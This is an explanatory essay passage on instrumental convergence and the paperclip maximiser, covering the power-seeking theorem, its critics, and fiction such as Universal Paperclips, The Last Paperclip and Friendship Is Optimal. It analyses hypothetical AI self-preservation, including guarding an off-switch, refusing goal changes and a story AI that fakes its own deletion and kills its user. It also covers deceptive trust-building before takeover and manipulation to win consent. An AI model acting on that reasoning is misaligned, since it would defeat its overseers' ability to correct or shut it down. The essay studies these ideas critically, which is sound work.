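The factory can also calculate how much to sacrifice to avoid being switched off. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the owner will switch it off after it has built 256 machines and before it has made any clips. This lowers its expected output from 512 clips to 0.8 × 512 = 409.6, so it would sacrifice up to 102.4 clips to remove the risk. For example, it could take 51 machines off production to guard the switch, which would lose only 102 clips. An agent that expects to achieve less will give up less to stay switched on. For a factory that planned to make just 10 clips, the same risk would lower expected output by only 2.

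The arithmetic doesn't imply that the agent should use guards. The agent wants clips to exist and doesn't care who owns them, so it could offer the owner every clip it makes in return for being left alone, without giving up anything it values. Whether it bargains or fights depends on what the owner wants and which method is more likely to work, and the example specifies neither. The factory in the example also has unlimited free wire, whereas the network in Dick's "Autofac" had a similar plan and ran short of minerals.

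### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of the claim that doesn't start from one particular goal. Their agent acts in a Markov decision process, a simplified world with a finite number of states. In each state it picks an action, which takes it to the next state, sometimes partly by chance. Each state gives a reward. The agent always knows which state it is in and follows an optimal policy, which collects as much reward as possible. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the agent gives to later rewards.

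Suppose a very patient agent of this kind stands at a junction. If it goes left, it shuts down for ever. If it goes right, it can settle permanently in any one of three rooms. The four outcomes have rewards of 9, 4, 2 and 1, in some order. Shutdown has the highest reward in six of the 24 possible orders. In the other 18, one of the rooms has it, so going right is optimal.

The word "tend" in the paper's title refers to a count of this kind. Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. Suppose the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, with the same pattern but different states. Suppose also that the agent can reach these states only through one of the two actions. Then the action with more options is optimal for at least as many of the reassignments as the other action.

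A further result covers agents that maximise their average reward over an endless future. For most reassignments of reward, such an agent avoids ending up in any one particular state for ever if it could stay in others instead. A shutdown state has no way out, so the agent usually avoids it. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favour staying away from the ghosts, including ones unrelated to the game's normal score.

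The paper defines power as the ability to achieve many different goals:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state *s*, R(s) is the reward for *s* itself, and E means the average over possible reward functions. The fraction at the front keeps the total from growing without limit when the agent is patient. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a very patient agent has a power of ½ when it can stay in only one state, ⅔ when it can choose between two and ¾ when it can choose among three.

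More power in this sense isn't always worth having. Turner and colleagues give a small example in which one step leads to a power of ¾ and another to ⅔. The step towards less power is optimal for two-thirds of the random reward functions, because the more powerful position is a detour for them.

The theorem applies to perfect agents in finite worlds they can fully observe. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to hold more widely, but they write that they haven't proved that superintelligent AI would seek power. They also conjecture that very patient agents tend to gather resources at the expense of everyone else. This conjecture matters most for the paperclip maximiser, because an agent can avoid shutdown without taking over the Earth.

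### Whether power attracts almost any agent

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to this way of counting. Suppose the engineers replace the single shutdown state with a network of states that he calls Dreamland. The agent can move freely inside Dreamland but can never leave, and it does only harmless things there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has ten states and the other side of the junction still has three rooms, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in 10/13 of the reassignments, or about 77%, so most reward functions now favour entering Dreamland.

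If this reasoning is sound, people can make a dangerous machine safe by telling it about Dreamland. Thorstad has more sympathy with the reply that an intelligent agent would see through the trick, because counting sheep in ten different states is hardly different from being switched off. If so, the original argument about shutdown was wrong to rely on the number of states, which was never a good guide to what agents want. This is a strong objection to using the theorem as a forecast. It doesn't affect the clip factory, where the reason to stay switched on comes from the 512 clips and not from a count of possible goals.

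Thorstad also separates what would help an agent from what the agent will do. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Wanting a monthly salary is also very different from wanting to rule the world. A paperclip maximiser has nothing to weigh against the money, so what would help it and what it will do are mostly the same, but they may differ greatly for an agent with several goals.

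He thinks future systems are more likely to resemble the second kind of agent. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up research if it were a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. The answer shows that the model could identify what was wrong with the plan, but it's much weaker evidence of what the model would do if it were actually running the laboratory. Researchers have since tested models' behaviour more directly.

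The philosopher Dmitri Gallow raises a related doubt about drawing conclusions from random goals. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), he argues that random desires only bias an agent towards certain choices and guarantee nothing. He finds a bias towards choices that leave more choices for later. But Thorstad reports that Gallow also thinks disempowering humans might not be such a choice, because it would leave the agent with fewer others to deal with.

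How much a bias matters depends on where the goals come from. At the junction, going right is optimal in 18 of the 24 cases, so it has a 75% chance of being optimal if all the cases are equally likely. But the agent never goes right if its designers make sure that shutdown has the highest reward, and it always does if they accidentally reward one of the rooms most. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to choose a good goal. The people who build a machine usually know something about how it got its goals, so the count is less useful to them than to someone who knows nothing about this.

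Tarsney asks how much such an ignorant observer could predict. His agents choose between branches of a decision tree, and each branch gives access to a set of gambles over final outcomes. The larger an agent's set of gambles, the more power it has. He gives the agent a random utility function on three conditions: he favours no outcome over another, he excludes no possible utilities in advance, and he assumes that the agent cares about something.

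If one branch offers every gamble that another does and a few more, a random agent is more likely to take it. If it widens the range of gambles in every direction, the agent is certain to take it and will even accept a small risk to get there. Survival nearly always fits this description, because a living agent can do nothing, which leaves the world roughly as its death would, or it can act.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and in those cases the ranking can fail. Suppose there are four outcomes. One branch lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. The other branch lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to ½, leaving each of the others at ⅙.

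| Agent | Expected utility of eliminating one | Expected utility of boosting one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0 and the others 1 | 1 | ⅚ |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and the others 0 | ⅓ | ½ |

Which branch is more powerful depends on the agent. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can reliably predict what random agents will choose. He concludes that the thesis has some truth but may be less predictive than people hope.

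The exception is an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning that it could bring about almost any outcome it likes. Such power would tempt nearly anyone, unless they were already comfortable or stood to lose a lot by trying. Much less follows from the thesis in a world full of other powerful agents, where seeking power is dangerous and rules out a quiet private life. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser is almost the ideal case for the thesis because it has self-copying probes and no rivals.

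Power also needn't come at other people's expense. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so meek that they would accept any topping someone suggested. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza. They could not all have this power if they cared about different toppings, and certainly not if one of them had a goal as different as making paperclips.

### "Universal Paperclips"

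Frank Lantz's browser game "Universal Paperclips" (2017) lets a person play the maximiser. It begins with a button labelled "Make Paperclip" and a counter that goes up by one with each click. The player sells the clips, buys wire, and soon buys machines that make clips automatically. According to Rhizome, the player can also use a program to learn how to beat the stock market, which pays for new machines much faster than selling clips does.

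As in the clip factory, a player who only makes clips falls far behind one who first invests in ways of making them. Players work this out without being told. Rhizome notes that they have to train themselves to stop maximising money, which is useful in the game only while it buys more clips.

Trust works in the same way. People in the game grant the machine more of it as the number of clips passes certain levels, and the player spends it on processors and memory. Curing cancer and achieving world peace also earn trust, so the player does humanity enormous good in order to make more clips. With enough trust, the player can release the HypnoDrones, which bring the whole world under the machine's control. After that, money and customers disappear from the game, and the player starts turning the planet into wire.

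This is the most convincing part of the game. Bostrom warned in 2012 that an agent whose only goal was to calculate pi might cooperate with people while this produced the most decimals, and would turn on them once it expected to get more by destroying them. Until the drones are ready, a machine that cures cancer to gain trust looks just like one that does so because it cares about the sick. Gaining trust also takes few resources and lowers the risk of being switched off, which reduced the clip factory's output by 102.4 clips.

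It's less clear that a machine would ever need to release the drones. Lantz chose to make them available, effective and necessary for reaching the later stages. If customers had been willing to trade the planet's iron for more cures, a patient player might have left them alone. Rhizome suggests that a sufficiently advanced AI would see humanity as a resource to harness. This might protect people, but only while they were more useful to the machine than whatever it could build out of the same materials.

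Players go along with all this because the game gives them one number to care about and doesn't count what they destroy. They want a higher count, not the paperclips themselves, which makes them more like the chess robot whose goal is a high count of wins than like Bostrom's machine. A player who found a way to edit the counter could set it to the largest number it can hold without harming anyone in the game.

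In the last stage, the player sends self-copying probes into space and divides a limited budget, again called trust, among abilities such as speed, replication and combat. Some probes undergo "value drift" and become Drifters, which stop working for the player and attack the remaining probes. Probes with more trust have more abilities but drift more often, so the machine, which escaped its makers' control, now has trouble controlling its own probes.

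A small error rate adds up over many generations. If each new probe has a 1% chance of losing the goal, and drifted probes never recover it, the chance that a probe 70 generations later still has it is 0.99^70, or about 49%. The maximiser should probably still expand. In the clip factory, a 1% chance that each new machine goes astray would reduce the output of the best plan from 512 to about 492 clips, still far better than 10. But this assumes that the stray machines do nothing worse than fail to make clips. If they fight, as the Drifters do, the maximiser might do better with fewer probes and more careful copying. Players of the game have to find a balance by trial and error.

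Once the player has used up all the matter in the universe except the machine's own parts, the leader of the Drifters offers passage to another universe, where the game can start again. If the player refuses, they dismantle the probes, the factories and finally the machine's processors and memory to make the last few clips.

### "The Last Paperclip"

*The Last Paperclip*, a short story on LessWrong, has a similar ending but partly takes the maximiser's side. In an opening note, the author says the story tries to make the best case for a claim they don't hold, that a superintelligent AI is "aligned by definition" if all we care about is whether it is interesting.

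In 2051 a benevolent AI called D governs the solar system and respects human freedom. A loner named Jon lives inside a comet and has asked D not to track him. He wants a paperclip for his manifesto, so he types a command to a new AI, but he leaves out the line that would have given it human values. The new AI, A, works out that if it printed a million clips straight away, Jon might stop it and D might notice. So it makes one box of clips, appears to delete itself, and hides its data in the memory of Jon's virtual girlfriend. More than 44 years later, when Jon's ship is far from the Sun, A reassembles itself and kills him.

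A's patience makes sense, because it gives up a million clips now for a chance at far more later, like the factory that builds machines first. The story is weaker earlier, when A decides that Jon's command to "make paperclips" means as many as possible. The command didn't specify a quantity, and a machine that took it to mean one box would have finished that afternoon. The plot also depends on D searching the ship atom by atom and still missing A, which several readers found hard to believe.

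A then fights D for the universe and exterminates a trillion alien species along the way. Its probes are about as intelligent as people. Some explore, some fight, and some herd clouds of paperclips to stop them collapsing into stars. They fight something close to religious wars over the best probe design, and tell one another stories because this helps the collective make clips more efficiently. The author argues that a universe like this wouldn't be dull.

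The case is stronger than it first appears, because a maximiser spread across billions of light years would need local agents that could think for themselves. But those agents could exchange measurements instead of stories, and the author chose the livelier version. One reader also objected that the events are interesting to us, while the maximiser itself might feel nothing. Even someone who cared only about interest would have to count the trillion species, most of which were presumably more interesting than paperclips.

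Another reader expected natural selection to take over once the probes began turning one another into clips. Probes that cared more about surviving than about paperclips would kill the rest, and a new kind of life would begin. Someone pointed out in reply that selection needs copying errors and enough generations for them to spread. The probes could check each copy's code with a cryptographic signature, and growing exponentially, they would fill the universe in only a few generations. On that view, a careful enough machine could avoid the Drifters in Lantz's game.

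The story follows one probe, D8, to a dead galaxy, where it waits beside a black hole for longer than the stars had burned. When two probes meet and there is nothing else left to use, the one that has made fewer clips is made into clips. D8 secretly enjoys winning these contests, which is odd because the number of clips would be much the same whichever probe was taken apart. It seems to want to make the clips itself. But after it has used up its last friend and waited a while for others, it starts on its own body, counting the clips it makes.

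## 2009 to 2016: stories of conflicting values and minds that keep their goals

Eliezer Yudkowsky's novella "Three Worlds Collide" (2009) is about three species that can bargain with one another, although each has values that at least one of the others can't tolerate. In his introduction on LessWrong, Yudkowsky says he wrote it "to illustrate some points on naturalistic metaethics", the study of what moral words could mean in a purely physical world.

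### Babyeaters and Superhappies

A human research ship visits an exploded star and finds an alien ship there. Its crew belong to a crystalline species that the humans name Babyeaters. According to *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, the first part of the novella, Babyeater parents may have a hundred children at a time, and though they love them, they eat nearly all of them. The children have full-sized brains and can talk, and they protest as their parents eat them.

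The ship's psychologist works out how this could have evolved. The Babyeaters' ancestors farmed crystal in tribes and kept all the tribe's children in one pen. Each parent gained by adding children to the pen, but the tribe couldn't feed them all. Tribes that culled the children raised stronger survivors, and they punished any parent who spared their own children. Honour, friendship and loyalty later developed from the same emotions, and the Babyeater word for "good" means "to eat children".

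The killing began as a way to avoid starvation, but the Babyeaters now want it for its own sake. They have the technology to limit themselves to one child and have decided against it. Later they send the humans a long argument for eating children, claiming in part that it speeds up evolution, which any species should want. The human pilot asks whether they have ever tried having thousands of children instead of hundreds, to speed it up further. They easily could but haven't, so faster evolution is probably not their goal.

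Behaviour often outlives its original purpose, as the human taste for sugar has, so this part of the story is believable. It's harder to believe that one act could become the basis of a whole morality. The Babyeaters also love their children, and that conflict would probably produce many dissenters, but Yudkowsky mentions only individual heretics, whom the others kill.

A third ship then arrives with a far more advanced species, the Superhappies. A single chemical system carries both their genes and their thoughts, so they talk by having sex, and they feel what others feel. They have abolished pain, embarrassment and romantic unhappiness among themselves, and they find it unbearable that humans haven't. The human crew's leader, Akon, tells their spokeswoman, the Lady 3rd, that humans have chosen to live this way. She replies that this "matters less to our values than to yours", and that a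 child in pain only wants the pain to stop.

Akon points out that the Superhappies also keep one kind of pain, sympathetic pain. The Lady 3rd says that if they ever met a species they couldn't repair, they would remove that pain from themselves and replace it with an urge to help. So their final goal is that nobody should suffer, not just that they feel better themselves, which they could achieve by caring less.

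### The offer and the two endings

The Lady 3rd proposes that all three species change:

| Species | What it gives up | What it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Babyeaters | Eating conscious children | Children that run and scream but become conscious only if they survive the hunt |
| Humans | Bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic unhappiness | Having extra infants and eating most of them before they become conscious |
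| Superhappies | Their simpler pleasures | More complex pleasures, art and humour, and the same extra infants |

Akon thinks this is remarkably fair. His own crew's best plan had been to alter the Babyeater children and sterilise or imprison the adults, and nobody had considered offering the Babyeaters anything in return.

But the Babyeaters refuse the payment. Compensation normally has to satisfy the person who receives it, and the Babyeaters value sacrificing a child they love, so infants that were never conscious may be worth very little to them. The Superhappies had expected the refusal and planned to respond with force. They destroy the Babyeater ship, which hasn't fired on anyone, and the Lady 3rd says that they "owed them nothing and promised them nothing".

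Yudkowsky wrote two endings. In the one he calls normal, Akon accepts the offer and the Superhappies come to Earth. By then a quarter of his crew have killed themselves, and so have many people on Earth, some of whom also killed their children. Akon is frightened, but he goes aboard, and in the last line he lives happily ever after.

In the "true" ending, the ship's Confessor, an adviser sworn never to take command, stuns Akon because Akon would keep his word. The crew have learned from the Babyeaters' scientific data that an ordinary ship can blow up a star, and that doing so closes the only route through it. They return to the human colony of Huygens, give a few hours' warning and destroy its sun, killing about 15 billion people, including the crew. The Superhappies can no longer reach the rest of humanity, but they can still reach the Babyeaters and rescue their children.

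The Lady 3rd assumes that if Akon accepts, most other human leaders will too. She may well be right about most of them, but the Superhappies lose the humans because she fails to anticipate that one man with a stun gun will resist.

Which ending is better depends partly on who judges it. Akon expects that the people of Earth, once the Superhappies have changed them, will regret the suicides much more than they do now, and will also regret every infant they didn't eat. The humans who blow up Huygens judge by the values they have before any change.

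### Why an agent would keep its goals

The usual argument for goal stability is that an agent can only judge by the values it has at the time. If somebody offered to alter a machine that wants only clips so that it wanted staples instead, the machine would judge the offer by its desire for clips.

| | Clips made | Staples made | Value by its present goal | Value by the altered goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
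| It keeps its goal | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| It accepts the alteration | 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 |

The machine refuses because it prefers 1,000 clips to 10. It knows that the altered machine would be delighted with its staples, but it wants neither staples nor delight. It can reach this decision without fearing change or being attached to its own identity.

Yudkowsky's best-known illustration is a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he knows that he would probably kill people if he took it, and he doesn't want anyone to die now. Telling him that he'd be happy about it afterwards wouldn't change his mind.

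This argument doesn't support the suicides in the first ending. Akon thinks people will still have art, stories and love after the change, so those who kill themselves would have kept some of what they value now, as with the 10 clips, but by dying they keep none of it. Their choice makes sense only if they consider the changed life worse than no life, or if they want above all not to take part in it.

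An agent can sometimes serve its present goal better by giving it up. Suppose a staple company promises to make 1,500 clips if the machine agrees to the alteration. If the machine trusts the company, it now expects 1,510 clips and should accept. Bostrom's 2012 paper lists goal stability among the common instrumental goals, but he also describes several cases like this. An agent may change its goal so that others can trust it as a partner. It may have preferences about its own preferences, like a smoker who wishes he didn't want cigarettes. It may also delete part of a complicated goal to save memory, if that part is very unlikely to matter.

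The Superhappies' offer to change themselves could be such a case. The change would be excellent by their present values, because two other species would stop suffering, while the Superhappies' own pleasures would become somewhat less simple without shrinking much overall.

A series of deals that each seem good can end badly. In 2012, the blogger Scott Alexander adapted the Gandhi example by offering him a million dollars to take a pill that makes him only 1% less reluctant to murder. Gandhi might accept, because he could do a lot of good with the money. But he would then be slightly less reluctant to murder when he considered a second offer, and less reluctant still when he considered a third. If Gandhi can see where this is heading, he should refuse the first pill or find a way to bind himself to stop.

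In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), the philosophers Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler reject the basic argument. They point out that this kind of rationality only requires an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has. Once the machine has stopped wanting clips, making clips isn't a means to any of its goals. So by dropping the goal, the machine hasn't failed to do anything its goals required.

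The objection seems right about goals in the everyday sense. Someone who plans to learn the piano and then loses interest hasn't made an error of reasoning. The objection is less persuasive for a machine that maximises expected utility, because its utility function already ranks future outcomes. At the time of the choice, that function ranks outcomes by the number of clips next year, and agreeing to the alteration leads to 990 fewer. A machine that always picks the action with the most expected clips won't agree, whether or not we call agreeing irrational. The objection still matters for agents that work differently, and for changes that nobody chooses. A mind whose goals drift as it learns may never face a decision like Gandhi's.

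### When unlike agents trade

Different goals can make trade easier. Suppose a clip maker can use only steel and a staple maker can use only brass, and each owns 50 tons of each metal. If they swap the metal they can't use, each ends up with 100 tons of the metal it wants. If both wanted only steel, they would have no reason to swap.

Agents with different values may prefer a deal to a fight even when they want the same material. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) argues that when such agents compete for power, they can often expect more from compromise than from a winner-takes-all contest. Tomasik, who wants to reduce suffering, suggests encouraging compromise through moral tolerance, democracy, trade and global governance.

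Suppose two agents both want the same 100 tons of metal, each values every ton equally, and the winner of a fight gets whatever is left:

| Clip maker's chance of winning | Metal destroyed in the fight | Clip maker expects | Staple maker expects | Clip maker's share in a deal that benefits both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 tons | 40 tons | 40 tons | Between 40 and 60 tons |
| 95% | 20 tons | 76 tons | 4 tons | Between 76 and 96 tons |
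| 100% | 20 tons | 80 tons | 0 tons | Between 80 and 100 tons |
| 100% | None | 100 tons | 0 tons | No such deal |

Being weak doesn't rule out a bargain. Even an agent that is certain to lose can get something if beating it would take a lot of resources. The clip maker has a reason to trade unless it is sure to win, would use no resources in winning, and could gain nothing else from the staple maker, such as skills or information. A superintelligence facing humans might be close to having no reason to trade, although fighting usually takes some resources.

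The Superhappies are close to it too. They think perhaps 15 to 30 times as fast as humans, and their ship grows by 2% an hour, so it could divide in two every 35 hours. Their bargaining position doesn't oblige them to learn human jokes. If they offer compensation anyway, it must be because they value fairness, and Akon suspects they would have made the same offer if they had been the weaker side. The humans' one advantage is that they can blow up a star, but they can't use it to get better terms, because announcing the plan would give the Superhappies a chance to stop it.

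A deal is also worth little if one side can break it safely. Before the Superhappies arrive, Akon won't fire on the Babyeaters because they haven't fired on him. He compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. His pilot had already noticed that the Babyeaters' restraint proves little. Their ship is so much weaker that shields wouldn't save it, so they lose nothing by leaving their shields down. Akon behaves decently, but his reasoning wrongly assumes that the two ships are evenly matched.

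### "Friendship Is Optimal"

"Friendship Is Optimal" is a 2012 story by a writer who uses the name Iceman. According to TV Tropes, the toy company Hasbro commissions an online game based on its *My Little Pony* series. Hanna, an AI expert who runs the game studio, builds CelestAI, an AI version of the ponies' ruler, Princess Celestia. CelestAI's one drive is to satisfy everybody's values "through friendship and ponies". It soon offers to upload people's minds into the game. Uploading destroys the original brain, and the person lives on as a pony.

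Without the words "through friendship and ponies", this would be one of the more generous goals in fiction. Those words limit which lives CelestAI may offer. Suppose a woman would rate her ordinary life at 50, a perfect life as a human gardener at 100, and a perfect life as a pony gardener, with pony friends, at 90. CelestAI offers her the pony life. She gains a lot by accepting, but she may never find out that a machine with a slightly different goal could have offered her the life she rates at 100. Someone who values solitude or being human might lose much more than 10 points.

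The condition is a believable mistake because it comes from a customer, a toy company that wants its product to feature its ponies. In a joking comment on Gwern Branwen's story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, Iceman argues that CelestAI is more likely than a paperclip maximiser because more people would try to build a CelestAI.

CelestAI may not upload anyone, or alter their mind, without their consent. This rule stops it from making people contented by force, as Williamson's humanoids do with surgery. But the rule requires only that people say yes, so getting them to agree becomes an instrumental goal. TV Tropes notes that CelestAI understands human psychology so well and has so much influence on the world that it could arrange events to make almost anyone agree.

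CelestAI can get consent by asking repeatedly, even if each request is unlikely to succeed. Suppose a reluctant man has a 5% chance of agreeing each time, and CelestAI asks him once a month for five years. The chance that he refuses all 60 times is 0.95^60, or about 5%. If he refuses, CelestAI asks again the next month, but once he agrees he can't reverse the decision, because his brain is gone. A fairer rule would limit how often CelestAI could ask and forbid it to make his ordinary life worse in the meantime.

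CelestAI has no reason to settle whether the pony is still the same man. Its goal requires a human mind with satisfied values, and the pony counts as one. It can then offer him small changes to his personality, each made only after he approves it. This is Alexander's version of the Gandhi pill, except that CelestAI can predict how the man will answer the next hundred offers. After enough changes, he might have very little in common with the person who first agreed, even though no step broke the rule.

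*Friendship is Optimal*, a discussion on a forum for the science fiction setting Eldraeverse, takes a fairly cheerful view of the story's outcome. Most people in the story survive as minds recognisably descended from who they were, and get what they value. The discussion calls this extremely lucky compared with what usually happens to people who build gods, but still says the rules on consent should have been tighter. TV Tropes reports that some readers needed to be told that the story was meant as cosmic horror, not wish fulfilment.

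The horror is clearer in what happens to everything that isn't human. CelestAI's goal gives no value to anything else, so it turns the Earth into computers to run more of the game, then spreads to other stars for more material. Some of the planets it reaches are sending out complex radio signals. It checks whether the inhabitants meet its definition of human, finds that they don't, and uses their planets too. For these aliens, CelestAI is no different from the paperclip maximiser. Whether a species gets paradise or extinction depends on a single definition, which Hanna presumably wrote with only her customers in mind.

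### "Crystal Society"

In Max Harms's novel *Crystal Society* (2016), the bargaining takes place inside one mind. A robot called Socrates has several goals, and each belongs to a separate character. The narrator, Face, wants to understand people and be admired by them. Its siblings include Safety, which wants to keep them all in existence, Growth, which wants power, and Wiki, which wants knowledge. They share one body, so they compete for control of it by spending strength, a kind of internal currency that they can earn by being useful to one another.

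An example that isn't in the novel shows why this might work. Suppose Socrates is invited to give an interview and also to attend a crowded party.

| | Value to Face | Value to Safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| Party | 3 | −7 | −4 |

If Face controlled the robot, the robot would go to both the interview and the party, and Face would score 9 and Safety −9. If Safety controlled it, the robot would stay at home. With a currency, Face can spend its strength on the interview and Safety on avoiding the party. Socrates then acts as a single agent would if it added the two columns together.

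A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi suggests a reason for this. Under fairly standard assumptions, a group that never passes up a choice all its members would prefer makes choices that maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. A society of goals might therefore look from outside like one agent with a complicated utility function.

But that requires the weights to stay fixed, and they change as strength passes from one part to another. If Face's score counts for less than a third of Safety's, the interview's total is negative and Socrates turns it down. Somebody who watched the robot accept one interview and refuse an identical one a month later would conclude that its goals had changed, even though Face and Safety each wanted the same things as before. A mind like this can change its choices while its parts keep their goals, which makes it harder to predict than a paperclip maximiser.

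The arrangement also gives each sibling a reason to get rid of the others, and they do scheme against one another. Face gets 6 from the bargain and would get 9 from sole control, so it keeps to the bargain only while a takeover would be too risky or take too many resources. People who talk to Socrates can't easily tell this from its manner. It is charming because Face wants admiration, and its charm doesn't show what Growth would do with the same body.

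### Whether different values are a reason for fear

In *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers how much we should fear other minds' values. Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile. A powerful AI with nearly all of our values but no capacity for boredom, for example, might fill the future with one excellent experience repeated for ever. The general worry is that two sets of values can agree about familiar choices but disagree completely about the best possible universe. Carlsmith quotes Scott Alexander's comparison with train lines that share a stretch of track, where your choice of train doesn't matter until the lines divide and take you to opposite sides of the map.

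Carlsmith asks why this wouldn't apply to people as well. Some of his friends would be content with endlessly repeated bliss or wonderful experiences inside a simulation, and Yudkowsky lists both among the ways to lose nearly everything of value. If small differences in values are this destructive, these friends are paperclip maximisers from Yudkowsky's point of view. Two perfectly selfish people are just as opposed, since each wants good things only for themselves. Most people might agree if they thought for long enough, but Carlsmith points out that nobody has shown this.

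The same reasoning also applies to a person's own future self. Someone who reads a book or falls in love may come out with slightly different values, so a person who took the reasoning seriously would have to trust only their present self to run the universe. This is the argument for goal stability taken to its extreme. Carlsmith doesn't accept the conclusion, and takes it as a reason to re-examine the premises. In particular, the argument assumes that somebody will get complete control of the future and push it as far as possible in one direction. If nobody does, people with different values have the familiar problem of balancing power.

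This seems a good reply to anyone who thinks that any difference in values is catastrophic. It's less reassuring about a mind that could take complete control, and Carlsmith doesn't claim that AIs are safe. Humans also have similar bodies, brains and upbringings, which may keep their values closer to each other's than to a machine's, though nobody knows whether that is close enough.

In a second essay, *Being Nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith argues that niceness isn't the same as having the right goals. A utilitarian with enough power who wanted to maximize pleasure would also have a reason to take people apart, because their atoms could produce more pleasure in another form. People are protected from each other partly because they give some weight to what others want, even when they don't want it themselves. He cites an interview in which Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine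 being trapped in a computer built by very slow aliens. In this scenario, Fridman could escape by killing them all, and both men agreed that he wouldn't.

A little niceness can change the outcome a lot, even when the clip maker can take all 100 tons without giving anything in return. Suppose it counts the staple maker's welfare at a tenth of its own. The first ton keeps the staple maker alive, which is worth 50 to the staple maker, and each further ton is worth 1. By giving up the first ton, the clip maker loses 1 and gains 0.1 × 50 = 5, so it gives up that ton. By giving up a second, it would lose 1 and gain only 0.1, so it keeps the other 99. The split is far from equal, but the staple maker survives, which no bargain could have achieved. Carlsmith similarly asks people to help other agents on those agents' own terms when it takes little to do so, and doesn't think anyone has to adopt a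 paperclip maximiser's goals.

He also thinks niceness involves respect for boundaries, which a weighted sum leaves out. He imagines a community of law-abiding people whose one odd habit is to spend their money on paperclips and stack the boxes in their gardens. Most of us would think this a waste, but a liberal society would leave them alone, as it does stamp collectors. But people may defend themselves against a machine that breaks into their homes to get at their atoms. So he separates the fear that AIs will kill or rob us from the fear that they will use their own share of the future on things we find pointless. Ordinary ethics is much clearer about the first fear than the second.

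By this standard the Superhappies are kind without being nice. They care intensely about how humans feel but give little weight to what humans choose. The Babyeaters are a harder case. Carlsmith notes that Yudkowsky had to make them eat conscious children to give his humans a good reason to interfere. If they had spent their resources on paperclips, the humans could have left them alone. Carlsmith agrees that preventing torture can justify crossing a boundary, and expects the same problem to arise on Earth if people become able to create suffering minds on their own computers.

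## Webcomics since 1998: robots, safeguards and happiness maximisers

In Mark Stanley's webcomic "Freefall", minds change gradually because of the company they keep, whereas the characters in "Three Worlds Collide" hold on to their values unless a more powerful species changes them. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Stanley, Mark*, the comic moved to the web from a fanzine in 1998, finished its first chapter in 2016 and began a second in 2019. TV Tropes reports that it had reached 4,000 strips by December 2023. Nearly all are a few panels long and end in a joke.

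*Freefall* takes place on Jean, a planet that colonists are still making habitable. It has 450 million robots and 40,000 humans, according to Stoddard in *Mark Stanley’s Freefall, Chapter 1 explores the rights of robots with humor*. Florence Ambrose, a genetically engineered wolf with the intelligence of a very bright human, works as an engineer for Sam Starfall, an alien who captains a ship and whose culture admires theft. Florence and most of the robots have something like Asimov's Three Laws built into their minds, and they must obey direct orders from humans.

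### How the robots' minds learn

The colonists never fully understood the robots they built. Fires, floods and an explosion had damaged their factory, so they couldn't make the artificial brain, or neural net, that the plans called for. They used an older design instead and got it working with artificial nerve fibres five to fifty times longer than usual, but kept poor notes on how they did it. In strips 1416 to 1418, in Comicslate's *Freefall 1411*, Florence learns that 30 to 50 per cent of each robot's net eventually shuts down, and that the robots fear they are dying. She recognises this as neural pruning, in which a growing brain drops some of its connections and works better afterwards. The robots agree that their thinking became clearer.

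Dr Bowman, who created Florence, also created the design. He is a chimpanzee, the last survivor of an earlier project to make animals as intelligent as people. In strip 2539, in Comicslate's *Freefall 2531* (2014), he tells Florence that her safeguards have a constant weight in her brain. As she learns, she takes more things into account, so the safeguards influence her decisions less.

A simple model shows how this works. Give the safeguards a weight of 10, and let L be the total weight of everything else the mind has learned to consider:

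safeguards' share of a decision = 10 / (10 + L)

| Weight of what the mind has learned (L) | Safeguards' share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 40 | 20% |
| 190 | 5% |

A robot in the last row will act against its safeguards only if what it has learned opposes them, on balance, by more than 10. That will hardly ever happen if most of what it has learned is fondness for people.

A lot depends on how the robots grow up. According to strip 2964, in Comicslate's *Freefall 2961*, a family's robot usually left home with the grown children and went through its pruning as it encountered new places and people. In strip 2970, Mr Ishiguro, an executive of the company that makes the robots, defends his decision to free the company's own robots. He says robots will imitate people, so people must behave the way they want the robots to behave.

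### Why the overseers wanted fixed safeguards

The people who oversaw Bowman's project wanted the safeguards to outweigh everything else for ever. For that to happen in the model, the weight of 10 would have to grow faster than L. Their wish is understandable, because nobody can promise the public that a robot will be safe if that depends on what the robot happens to learn. Bowman admits in strip 2536 that he had hoped humans wouldn't find out for a generation or two that minds like Florence's could go against them.

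Each overseer was sure that they alone knew which thoughts were right, so the overseers never got their way. Bowman encouraged the quarrel until time ran out, and his own design went ahead. The episode shows a practical difficulty with fixed safeguards, that somebody has to choose them, though it doesn't show who was right.

Bowman argues against them in strips 2537 and 2538. He compares robots that always put human desires first to a paperclip maximiser, and asks Florence what the result would be. She answers, "A human maximizer." This would be good for humans and bad for anything else, which on Jean includes Florence and Sam. He adds that no one is smart enough to anticipate everything. In a thousand years, he says, intelligent space hamsters might have taken over the galaxy, and robots need minds flexible enough to cope.

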